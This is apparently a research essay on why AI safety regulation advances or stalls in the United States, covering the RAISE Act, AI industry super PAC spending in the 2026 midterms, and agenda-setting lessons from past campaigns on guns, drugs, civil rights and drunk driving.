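In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes. The bill would have died if Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by the end of the year. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Hochul first proposed replacing nearly all of it with text modelled on SB 53. Legislators resisted, and she signed the bill on 19 December after they agreed to amend it.

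| | Bill the legislature passed in June | Version agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Illegal | No such rule |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |

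Legislators did keep some provisions that go further than California's. Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and they must pay for a new state office that will oversee them.

The rule against releasing dangerous models came closest to what AI risk campaigns want, because it was the only provision that could have kept a finished model off the market. Negotiators dropped it six months after the legislature's vote, in a month when 1% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict that companies win this way. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the law after the cuts were agreed.

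Democrats controlled both state governments, so neither state is a good guide to the whole country. But their laws show that a bill can pass despite a shortage of concerned voters when one party is in charge and the largest companies accept the text.

### The federal ban and the White House accord

In 2025 the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on states enforcing most of their AI laws to a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip its own version of the ban from the bill. In this case, AI companies and their allies were the side trying to change the law.

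Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, attributes the defeat of this ban and later attempts at one to a broad coalition, ranging from artists in Nashville to people who predict AI catastrophe on Steve Bannon's talk show. They all disliked either the ban or Ted Cruz, the Texas senator who championed it. Leicht adds that the coalition agrees on little now that the question is what the rules should be. This supports the idea that the lack of an agreed proposal is itself an obstacle.

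The 99 votes are therefore a poor measure of support for AI safety rules. A senator who wanted to protect musicians could vote the same way as one who supported states' rights. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once it was clearly going to fail.

Stopping a bill is generally weaker evidence of political strength than passing one. Supporters of a federal law usually need a majority of the House, 60 of the 100 senators and the president's signature, while opponents can win with 41 senators or the president alone. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Bloomberg's account of the midterms in NDTV Profit, makes the same point about why access to a few legislators is valuable to the industry. The veto of SB 1047 needed only one governor, so it is weaker evidence of the industry's strength than a victory in both houses would have been. The budget bill was an exception,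 because it needed only a simple majority and opponents of the ban had to find 51 votes to remove it, but they did not have to agree on a replacement.

The administration then tried other routes. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept burdensome ones. In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to override state AI laws. The nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, the largest of the AI industry's super PAC networks, endorsed the framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. The organised opposition to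 AI rules thus includes the federal government, which can act without winning a vote in Congress.

Fear of China may explain some of this, but its effect is hard to separate from that of lobbying, because the industry makes the same argument. In January 2026 the leaders of Leading the Future warned lawmakers against "demagoguery that would cause us to fall behind". But a transparency law would do little to slow a company, so fear of losing a race seems a weak reason for opposing Fiefia's bill.

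The September 2026 accord tests the salience explanation in more favourable conditions, because the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic were recent news. If only attention had been missing, one might expect binding rules to follow, but the White House and leading AI companies settled on voluntary commitments. These suit a president who, as the Cato Institute notes, has favoured a light-touch approach based on self-regulation. The test is weak, though, since Congress rarely passes a major law within weeks of an event, and an election was approaching.

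### What the super PACs bought

Leading the Future started in August 2025 as a copy of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who want rules the group opposes, and giving money to allies in both parties. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws.

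A rival network, Public First, launched a few months later to support stricter rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Both sides therefore depend heavily on money from AI companies and their investors, and the industry is divided over regulation.

Neither network talked much about AI to voters. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* found that ads from AI-linked groups usually avoided the subject. They promised Democrats that a candidate would stand up to Trump and told Republicans that Trump had endorsed the candidate. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes an ad for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, that relied on praise from Trump.

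Leading the Future had an obvious reason to leave AI out of its ads, since the light regulation it favours is unpopular. Public First's position is popular, so its strategists would probably have advertised AI safety if they had thought it won votes. Their choice to leave it out is better evidence of low salience than another poll would be, because they were spending millions of dollars on their guess about what moves voters.

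The money seemed to work best in contests that few people follow. By early summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu. In a Texas congressional primary, its Republican arm paid about $747,000 for almost half of the ads promoting Chris Gober, the eventual nominee (The Texas Tribune, 2026). In Montana, a candidate lost a Republican primary by 30 points after the same network spent $877,000 on his opponent. Some of the candidates it backed would have won anyway, because a group that wants allies in Congress has good reason to back favourites.

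The exception was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the co-sponsor of the RAISE Act. Groups on the other side spent more, though estimates range from about $13 million to nearly $19 million (the higher figure is from Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). Bores came second to Micah Lasher on 23 June, with 35% to Lasher's 39.1% when 85% of the vote had been counted (HR NEWS, 2026).

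Leading the Future got the result it wanted in a narrow sense. But Lasher, the winner, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so the race is not evidence that industry money defeats candidates who want AI rules. Lasher also had endorsements from the governor and the retiring congressman, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf. Bores told Sledge that the attacks had helped to raise the profile of AI, and some observers thought they had also helped his campaign by letting him run against the industry.

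Sledge calculated that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it on Bores's race. They then largely stopped, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. By 26 October Public First had spent $1.1 million on the general election. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million, less than a third of it on competitive seats, and still had $34 million in the bank.

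Sledge's explanation is that the industry realised how unpopular AI had become. Several details support this. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the attacks on Bores. Another donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson had planned to spend in 50 to 60 races, but the group backed 17 congressional candidates.

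Leading the Future gave a different reason, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. It thought money worked better in primaries, where an ad can make an unknown candidate familiar and influence what he says about AI. This is plausible too, since the primary usually decides who wins a safe seat. Public First also cut back, even though voters like its position, so embarrassment about AI can't fully explain the cuts. Probably the networks always meant to favour primaries and then pulled back further than they had planned.

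The industry can also stop airing ads and still keep its influence. The Brockmans gave as much to Trump's super PAC as to Leading the Future. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Because the industry mostly needs to stop bills, the president's goodwill may be more useful to it than a few dozen House seats.

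### Candidates who ran on AI

Both networks could claim success in November. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of their 48 races, with two still undecided in NDTV Profit's count, and Public First's won 10 of 17. These win rates are weak evidence of voters' views on AI, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, some with hardly any record on the subject. The results for candidates who themselves talked about AI or data centres are better evidence.

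| Candidate | Race | Connection to AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democrat | US House, New York, primary | Co-sponsored the RAISE Act | Lost |
| Doug Fiefia, Republican | Utah Senate | Refused to abandon his AI transparency bill | Won |
| Scott Wiener, Democrat | US House, San Francisco | Wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 | Won |
| Manny Rutinel, Democrat | US House, Colorado | Made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign | Won |
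| Annie Andrews, Democrat | US Senate, South Carolina | Called her opponent "Data Center Darline" | Won |
| Sherrod Brown, Democrat | US Senate, Ohio | Campaigned on unease about data centres | Won |
| Gina Hinojosa, Democrat | Governor of Texas | Campaigned on unease about data centres | Won |

Andrews's victory over the Republican senator Darline Graham was the biggest surprise. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, and two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham. Attention was high, and the industry's side lost despite its money. But Democrats won both chambers of Congress that night, with some unexpected wins. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, which suggests that their party hurt them more than the source of their money did.

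Wiener's race is more informative in one respect, because his opponent, Connie Chan, was also a Democrat. He won even though Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047 and was retiring from the seat, endorsed Chan. Still, the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026) describes him as known for his work on housing and transgender rights. In his victory statement, AI came after housing, health care, clean energy and several other subjects.

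Few of these campaigns were mainly about catastrophe. Andrews wanted phone-free schools and more protection for children online, and the candidates in Ohio and Texas talked about data centres. In an October New York Times/Siena poll cited by the Cato Institute, less than 1% of voters called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. These races don't show that support for limits on advanced AI wins elections.

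These results weaken the idea that supporting AI regulation loses elections. Legislators considering an AI bill can see that Wiener, Rutinel and Fiefia all sponsored one and won. Some politicians who had accepted the industry's help also departed from its position. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, and he later came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed. The threat of industry opposition may still have deterred others, because election results don't show when a legislator decides against writing a bill after seeing what happened to Bores.

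### Would removing one obstacle be enough?

AI rules may have no single binding constraint, because lobbying and low salience reinforce each other.

Suppose a governor expects to lose 2 votes in every 1,000 if she vetoes a strict AI bill, because few voters will notice. If she signs it, she expects to lose 10, because companies will fund her opponent and warn of lost jobs. She vetoes it. A campaign could change her decision by making the public care enough that she would lose more than 10 votes by vetoing. Legislators could also change it by softening the bill until she would lose fewer than 2 by signing. Either change would be enough, so the veto depends on both low salience and organised opposition. SB 53 and the RAISE Act look like examples of the second change.

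Attention can also make lobbying less effective. Ravi Mangla, of the progressive Working Families Party, told The Nation that attacks tend to backfire when voters learn who is paying for them. If publicity raises the number of votes a governor would lose by vetoing a bill from 2 to 6, and cuts the number lost by signing it from 10 to 5, the governor signs. The campaign then needs much less public concern to win than if the industry's influence had stayed the same. This is the strongest argument for the campaigns' strategy, and it holds even if organised opposition is strong.

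Raising salience works less well in Washington. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. Higher salience might win over some Republican senators, but it would have to win over many of them, or the president, and supporters would need to have agreed on a bill by then.

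Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress will now fear voters more than the industry's money. The Cato Institute expects agreement to be easiest on narrower issues such as privacy and children's use of chatbots, which would leave the most advanced systems alone.

A bill requiring independent safety standards would be the clearest test, since 86% of adults supported such standards in a Quinnipiac poll. If the bill died in committee with little comment, low salience would look like the main obstacle. If 41 senators blocked it while voters were paying attention, campaigns would need to find out what those senators feared more than the voters' reaction.

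## What makes an issue rise and fall on the public agenda?

An issue usually rises on the public agenda because an event, a run of news coverage or a politician has drawn attention to it, and it usually falls back within months. Guns and drugs both rose very fast in American polls, for different reasons, and neither stayed at its peak for long. AI risk campaigns hope to raise their issue themselves and keep it high on the agenda.

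### Guns and drugs

Since 2001, an average of about 1% of Americans have named guns when Gallup asks about the country's most important problem. On 14 February 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. The share naming guns rose from under 1% early that month to 13% in early March, the highest since Gallup began counting these answers in 1994. By early May it had fallen to 3%, according to Gallup's *In the News* (2018). The share rose and fell in a similar way after other shootings.

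| Shooting | Before | First poll afterwards | Peak | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandy Hook school, December 2012 | 0% | 4% | 7%, April 2013 | close to 0% |
| Parkland school, February 2018 | under 1% | 13% | 13%, March 2018 | 3%, May 2018 |
| Buffalo supermarket and Uvalde school, May 2022 | 1% | 8% | 8%, June 2022 | 1%, March 2023 |

The Sandy Hook peak is uncertain. Later Gallup articles give 7% for April 2013, but Gallup's *Prioritizing Gun Violence Reduction Measures*, published that month, gives 4%.

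Shootings raise the share of people who call guns the country's biggest problem more than they raise support for stricter gun laws. After Parkland, that share rose by more than 12 points from almost nothing, while support for stricter laws rose by 7 points to 67%. Gallup's *Public Pressure for Gun Legislation Up After Shootings* shows that support then slipped to 52% by October 2021 and returned to 66% after Uvalde. A majority wanted stricter laws throughout, but many people called guns the country's biggest problem for only a few weeks at a time.

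Drugs rose much higher, and no single disaster explains the rise. In May 1989, 27% of Americans called drugs the most important problem. On 5 September, President George H. W. Bush used his first televised address from the White House to call drugs the "gravest domestic threat facing our nation today" (Bush, 1989, *Address to the Nation on the National Drug Control Strategy*). Gallup interviewed 1,238 adults two to five days later, and 63% named drugs. Only wars and economic disasters had ever scored as high, according to an archived Pew Research Center report.

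The concern didn't last. Reason's *Reality Check* (1990) cites a New York Times/CBS News poll in which the figure fell from 64% to 10% within a year. Gallup's figure was 18% by July 1990 and 8% by March 1992, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. The bureau's table puts the peak at 27% because it leaves out the September 1989 poll. It therefore misses most of the rise, which is a good reason not to judge an issue by one reading a year.

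Meanwhile, drug use had been falling. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Drug Use Drops but Crack Addiction Soars* (1989) describes a federal household survey in which the number of Americans who had used an illegal drug in the past month fell from 23 million in 1985 to 14.5 million in 1988. But the number who used cocaine at least once a week rose from 647,000 to 862,000, and the survey left out prisoners and the homeless. Bush's drug policy chief, William Bennett, also said drug deaths and drug crime were up. People had some reason to worry, but drug use can't have changed enough in under four months to explain a rise of 36 points.

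Beckett (1994), in *Setting the Public Agenda*, compared public concern about crime and drugs with official statistics, news coverage and government initiatives. Concern was associated with government initiatives and, to some extent, with media coverage, but not with the reported amount of crime or drug use. The household survey of drug use ran only every few years at the time, so it is poorly suited to explaining polls that moved within months. Her result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the public's priorities simply follow the size of a problem.

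### How coverage changes what people think important

Most people learn about national problems from the news, so editors influence which problems the public considers important. Editors choose which stories to run and how prominently. Readers infer that a long story at the top of the front page is about something important. When later asked what matters, they name that subject, whatever they think the government should do about it. Researchers call this *agenda-setting*. McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), borrowed the idea from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote that the press is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

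Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested whether news coverage influences which issues voters consider important during the 1968 presidential election. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues the government should concentrate on, and measured how much attention each issue got in the nine newspapers, magazines and television newscasts that supplied most of the town's political news. The correlation between voters' priorities and news coverage was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' priorities matched the news as a whole more closely than news about their preferred candidate, so they were apparently not just picking up their own side's concerns.

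A correlation between news coverage and public concern can't show which came first. Editors might have been covering what readers already cared about, or editors and readers might have been reacting to the same events. McCombs and Shaw thought both explanations unlikely. Five of the nine outlets were national and the other four came from nearby cities, so none was probably following Chapel Hill's tastes, and voters had few ways to learn about national events except through the news. The second argument is stronger for foreign policy than for prices, which people see every time they shop. Later studies mostly found weaker but still substantial correlations, of 0.5 or more, according to a review by McCombs.

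Experiments can show whether news coverage drives public concern or follows it. In *Experimental Demonstrations of the “Not-So-Minimal” Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) showed people television newscasts over several days, secretly edited to include more stories about a particular problem. Viewers came to see that problem as more important and gave it more weight when they judged the president's performance. This second effect matters to politicians because coverage of an issue can change what voters blame them for without changing voters' opinions on the issue. Iyengar and Kinder later extended the work in their book *News That Matters*.

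*Messages received* calls laboratory work of this kind the most convincing evidence of media effects up to that time, but cautions that the findings may not carry over to ordinary life. People at home can change the channel, and they see dozens of other stories the same week.

### An experiment with real news

In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) persuaded 48 mostly small news outlets to take part in an experiment outside the laboratory. In each trial, two to five outlets agreed on a subject within one of eleven policy areas, such as immigration, abortion or water, and wrote articles about it. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and randomly assigned the outlets to publish in one of them. They ran 35 trials between October 2014 and March 2016. Because they chose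 the week at random, other news could not systematically explain the results.

On the first day, Twitter posts about the policy area rose by 19.4%. The effect then shrank to roughly zero by the sixth day. In total, the articles produced 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of an average day's volume, or an increase of about 10% over the whole week. Each trial added about three articles, so each article led to roughly 4,500 posts. The increase came from more people posting, rather than the same people posting more often, and was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

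The articles also shifted the balance of opinion in the posts 2.3 points towards the view they expressed, though perhaps only because people who already held that view spoke up. King and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone came to rank the issue higher, and the trials mostly took place in quiet weeks. Large outlets may have much bigger effects. In one non-randomised case, a New York Times story about fracking and drinking water preceded a one-day rise in posts of more than 300%.

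Later work suggests that media outlets have only a modest influence on individual readers. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with a major outlet, on subjects including crime, the economy and the environment, and describes the influence on citizens' knowledge and views as limited. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because an article can get people talking without changing much of what they know or believe.

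These results suggest that a campaign can get an issue discussed but will have trouble keeping it under discussion. Three articles produced less than a week of extra conversation. An issue that has to compete with the economy for months would need a steady supply of new stories, and editors eventually run out of reasons to print the same warning.

### Why attention fades

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public alarm about most domestic "crises" reflects a regular cycle of interest and boredom more than any change in the problem. He divided this *issue-attention cycle* into five stages:

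1. A problem exists and may alarm experts, but most people haven't noticed it.
2. An event or discovery alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them would have to give something up.
4. Interest declines. Some people feel discouraged or threatened, others are bored, and another issue is entering the second stage.
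5. The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes that governments created during the second stage remain.

Downs expected only some issues to go through this cycle. In those, the problem directly hurts only a minority, the arrangements that cause it benefit many people or a powerful few, and the subject isn't exciting enough to hold an audience. The economy can stay near the top of Gallup's list for years because it directly affects a large share of the public. AI in 2026 looks closer to Downs's description. Millions of people find it useful, companies make a lot of money from it, and the catastrophe that campaigns warn about hasn't hurt anyone yet.

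The drug scare fits the cycle fairly well. Guns fit it less well, since mentions fall by half in a month, probably before most people have considered what they would have to give up under a new law. Competition for attention may explain that drop better than boredom does. Drugs pushed other subjects aside in 1989, when the share naming the economy fell from 34% in May to 16% in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *63% Call Drugs Nation’s Biggest Problem*.

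The cycle is also hard to test. Downs allowed its stages to vary in length from issue to issue, so almost any rise and fall will seem to fit. The cycle is more useful as a warning to expect a decline than for predicting its timing.

The fifth stage matters most to campaigns, because a law can outlast the attention that produced it. Public concern alone does not determine how much a legislature can do before attention fades.

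### When attention changes policy

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed officials and lobbyists in health and transport policy in the late 1970s to find out why some ideas were taken seriously. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three processes that run largely independently. Disasters, statistics or complaints lead officials to see some conditions as problems. Specialists develop proposals, often years before anybody asks for them. Elections, shifts in public mood and pressure from organised groups change the politics. When a problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together, a *policy window* opens, usually briefly, and someone who has been waiting with a proposal can attach it to the problem.

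This helps explain why salience and new laws don't always rise and fall together. Guns reached 13% in March 2018, when Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, but Gallup noted that tougher federal restrictions did not follow. In June 2022 only 8% named guns, but Congress passed what Gallup called the most significant gun legislation since the early 1990s. Democrats were in power, and by the time Gallup finished interviewing, a bipartisan group of senators had almost completed a compromise that enough of their colleagues could accept.

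A disaster is the most obvious way to open a policy window, but many disasters change nothing. Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997) to find out why. He called a disaster a *focusing event* if it was sudden and fairly rare, harmed an identifiable place or group (or revealed that worse harm was possible), and became known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Such an event changes policy when groups that want change use it to argue that existing policy has failed, legislators hold hearings on that argument, and a stalled proposal starts to move.

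Birkland found that what Congress discussed after a natural disaster depended on whether there were organised advocates for prevention. Seismologists and engineers pressed for better earthquake preparation, so a large earthquake led Congress to discuss whether policy was adequate. Few organised groups pressed for preventing hurricane damage, and after hurricanes Congress talked mostly about relief for the victims.

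Oil spill legislation shows how long a proposal may have to wait. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for spills, partly because its members disagreed over whether a federal law should override stricter state ones. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, and the Oil Pollution Act became law the next year. In May 1989, 52% of Americans said they had followed the spill very closely, according to the Pew Research Center. More people, 69%, had followed the rescue of a girl who fell into a well in Texas that closely, but the rescue gave legislators very little to vote on. The spill gave people who wanted stricter rules someone to blame and a bill to support.

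Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that most policies stay nearly the same for years and then change suddenly. During the stable period, a small group of specialists controls an issue, and the few outsiders who notice it share the specialists' favourable view. Critics gain influence by giving the issue a different image or by taking it to another *venue*, such as a court, a state legislature or a rival committee. New participants attract more attention, which draws in others, until the old arrangement collapses and a new one replaces it.

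American nuclear power is their best-known example. In the 1950s people associated it with cheap, modern energy, and one government commission and one congressional committee dominated policy on it. By the 1970s its critics had made safety the main topic and taken their case to courts, states and other committees. Utilities had stopped ordering new reactors by the end of the decade.

Baumgartner and Jones's account suggests that slow progress is poor evidence that a campaign is failing, since pressure may build for years with little visible effect. But a campaign that is going nowhere looks the same. Their idea of venues also helps explain the struggle over state AI laws, because a single federal rulebook would close off state legislatures, the venue where campaigns have won most.

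### Why a rise after a campaign proves little

In September 1989, several possible causes came at almost the same time. Bush gave his speech on the 5th, two days before Gallup began its phone interviews. Drug coverage in major newspapers, news magazines and wire services had quadrupled since June, and all three television networks had recently devoted a week to the subject. Colombia was fighting its drug traffickers after a wave of assassinations, and 34% of Americans were following the fight very closely.

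Bush's speech alone probably doesn't explain the public's concern about drugs. Only 39% of the public saw any of it, and 14% watched all of it. Most of the others must have heard about drugs from reporters, who were covering the speech along with everything else. Bush may also have chosen the subject because the public already cared about it, since 27% of Americans named drugs in May. The issue was by then far more salient than AI has ever been.

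The gun figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. Sandy Hook explains the first jump to 4%, but if mentions did reach 7% in April 2013, that was four months after the shooting, while President Obama was pressing for a bill and Congress was debating it. Gallup reports that mentions fell close to zero after the bill failed. Politicians probably kept public attention on guns while they were working on the bill, and they worked on it partly because the public was concerned.

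Campaigners have good reason to advertise when an issue is already in the news, as AI was after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Salience will almost always rise during a campaign run at such a time, but the better the timing, the harder it is to tell what the spending achieved.

Suppose a campaign advertises for a month in which an AI accident makes the news and a senator gives an angry speech about it. The share of people who name AI rises from 1% to 4%. The campaign could claim credit for all three points, and nobody could prove it wrong. If it had advertised in 20 towns drawn at random from a list of 40, people in all 40 towns would have heard about the accident and the speech. If 5% of people then named AI in the towns with advertisements and 4% did in the others, that would suggest the advertisements added one point and other causes added three.

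Measuring that one-point effect would be expensive. With 1,000 interviews in each group of towns, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.8 points, too large to distinguish the effect from none. The campaign would need about 6,700 interviews in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, and more if the towns differed much from one another. A cheaper test would copy King and colleagues by pairing similar weeks, tossing a coin to decide which week in each pair gets the publicity, and counting something plentiful, such as posts or calls to legislators. The campaign would have to stay silent in the other week, which would be hard for people who think the matter is urgent.

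## Which issues gained salience through campaigning rather than events?

Civil rights in the early 1960s is the best-documented case of campaigners turning an issue into a national priority, and drunk driving in the 1980s comes second. Pollution, nuclear weapons and climate change also gained attention during campaigns, but accidents, presidents or official reports were drawing attention to them at the same time.

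The cases can be compared on four points: whether surveys or news coverage show a rise in salience, what else happened at the time, what the campaigners did, and which policies followed and lasted. If the rise began before the campaign, something else started it. If a disaster came just before the rise, it is unclear whether the disaster or the campaign caused it.

### Civil rights

In December 1962, about 5% of Americans called civil rights the country's most important problem. By mid-1963, 48% did, and the share then fell almost as quickly as it had risen. Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, compared these poll answers with records of Black-led protests, speeches in Congress and nearly 275,000 front-page headlines from seven newspapers. He wanted to know whether activists had put the issue on the agenda or had followed politicians who were already raising it.

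Civil rights organisers often held protests in the morning so that planes could carry the film to New York in time for the evening news. They chose Selma, Alabama, partly because it was near the television stations in Montgomery. They also chose Selma and Birmingham because they expected the police chiefs there to lose their tempers and shock white viewers elsewhere. In Albany, Georgia, the police chief deliberately kept his officers restrained. When some protesters there threw bricks and bottles, the New York Times put it on the front page, and Martin Luther King called off further protests.

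The attacks on peaceful marchers were therefore events that a campaign had helped bring about. The organisers didn't control the police, but they had picked places where an attack was likely and television crews were close by.

President Kennedy may also explain part of the rise. He announced a civil rights bill on television in June 1963, a few weeks after the violence in Birmingham. Wasow tried to establish who moved first with Granger causality tests, which check whether one series of data helps to forecast another. For example, if tomorrow's civil rights headlines can be predicted noticeably better from today's headlines and protests than from today's headlines alone, protests "Granger-cause" headlines.

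Peaceful protests helped to forecast the next day's headlines and congressional speeches about civil rights, and a month's protests helped to forecast the share of people who named civil rights the following month. Speeches and headlines also had forecasting power of their own, so politicians and editors mattered as well. Presidential campaigns apparently didn't raise concern about civil rights, which was flat or falling before each election. Wasow also looked for links that shouldn't exist, such as peaceful protests forecasting headlines about riots, and found none in 17 of 18 tests.

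The tests have weaknesses. Organisers could time a march for a week when Congress was due to debate a bill, and the march would predict speeches it hadn't caused. Pollsters asked about the most important problem at irregular intervals, so Wasow filled in the missing months from the polls on either side, which adds no information. His list of peaceful protests came from an index to the New York Times, so it omits any that the newspaper didn't cover. He excluded the Times's own headlines from the comparison, but other editors probably ignored many of the same protests, which would exaggerate the link between protest and coverage. Even so, researchers have nothing as detailed for the other campaigns.

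Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in July 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in August 1965, five months after police in Selma beat marchers on "Bloody Sunday". Both laws outlasted the burst of public attention, though the Supreme Court struck down a central part of the Voting Rights Act in 2013.

### When protest draws attention to something else

Hundreds of Black-led protests turned violent between 1964 and 1971. The New York Times ran more and longer articles about protests when protesters were violent, and placed them nearer the front page, even after Wasow accounted for police violence. But this coverage drew the public's attention to a different problem from the one the protesters were raising. The share of Americans who named crime, riots and similar concerns, which Wasow calls "social control", rose from single digits to about 41% in August 1967.

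To find out how reporters described the protests, he collected 3,213 articles about 500 protests picked at random. The word "march" was about two and a half times as common in articles about peaceful protests, and "shot" was about three times as common in articles about violent ones. Neutral words also appeared in different contexts. In articles about peaceful protests, a "store" was often the target of a boycott or sit-in, while 77% of the articles about violent protests that mentioned a store also used the word "riot". When police attacked peaceful protesters, coverage increased but still focused on rights.

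Voters seem to have reacted in opposite ways to peaceful and violent protests. Wasow compared similar counties and found that the Democrats, by then the party more associated with civil rights, gained 1.6 to 2.5 points in presidential elections where a peaceful protest had taken place within 100 miles in the previous two years. They lost 2.2 to 5.4 points near violent protests.

Counties that had protests may have differed from others in ways the census did not record, so Wasow used rain, which affected protests but had nothing to do with politics. After King's assassination on 4 April 1968, 137 protests turned violent, nearly all within a week. Rain keeps people at home, so some places avoided violence partly by luck. If rainy and dry places were otherwise alike, a difference in how they voted that November would reflect the effect of the violence.

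By this method, violent protests lowered the vote share of the Democratic candidate, Hubert Humphrey, by about 5.6 to 7.9 points in nearby counties that were at least 90% white. Rain in the days before the assassination, or later in April when there were few protests, had no clear relationship with the vote. This supports the method, because rain should matter only when it can prevent a protest. Wasow then simulated the election 10,000 times without the April violence, using a more cautious estimate of about 2 points for its effect, and Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations.

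Statisticians distrust this use of rain. *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, objects that one storm covers hundreds of counties, so a study of 2,758 places may contain only five or ten separate comparisons. More broadly, Mellon argues in *Rain, rain, go away* that weather probably affects any given outcome by several routes, since researchers have used it to study so many different causes. He lists 194 routes that could spoil such studies. For example, a wet week might also affect trade or travel.

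Another reason for caution is that the direction of Wasow's effect is more believable than its size. When he compared counties near the same protests directly with other counties, without using rain, the loss was only 1.6 to 1.8 points, a third of the rainfall estimate or less.

The rainfall test also covers only violent protests, because the data record 18 peaceful Black-led protests in the four weeks after King's death. The claim that peaceful protest raised the salience of civil rights is based on the timing of protests, headlines and polls, and the claim that it won votes is based on the county comparisons.

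### Drunk driving

Drunk driving killed many people for years before the American public paid much attention. *How Americans Learned to Condemn Drunk Driving*, by the historian Barron Lerner, describes a 1968 report estimating that alcohol was involved in 800,000 crashes and 25,000 deaths a year. By 1980 the estimate was about 30,000 deaths. If the two figures are comparable, deaths rose by a fifth in twelve years, which is not a sudden surge. Lerner writes that people took notice only when victims began telling their stories in public.

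In 1980 Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) after a drunk driver killed her daughter Cari. The group had chapters in California and Maryland within a year, according to EBSCO's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) begins*, and its members lobbied legislators and traffic safety officials. According to MADD's own history, quoted by MatchPro, there were 100 chapters by 1982 and 129 new laws against drunk driving by 1983. President Reagan invited MADD to take part in a national commission on drunk driving. In July 1984 he signed a law that pushed states to raise the drinking age to 21 by threatening to withhold some of their highway money.

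Polls on the country's most important problem are little help in measuring the salience of drunk driving, which is probably too narrow a subject to show up in them. By 1983, 84% of Americans had heard of MADD. In a 1990 survey, Americans named drunk driving as the top problem on the country's highways, but that only ranks it against other road problems, and few people are likely to have put it above unemployment.

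News coverage is a better measure of drunk driving's salience. Yanovitzky (2000), in *Mass Media, Social Control, and Health Behavior Change*, analysed nearly 16,000 national news stories on the subject from 1978 to 1995. He found that the grassroots movement was instrumental in getting drunk driving into the news, but no more influential than policymakers. Policymakers tended to adopt the solutions advocated in the news stories. A campaign that gets its preferred solution into the news may therefore influence a law without meeting legislators. However, Yanovitzky found that news stories mattered to policymakers mainly when they were already very active on the subject.

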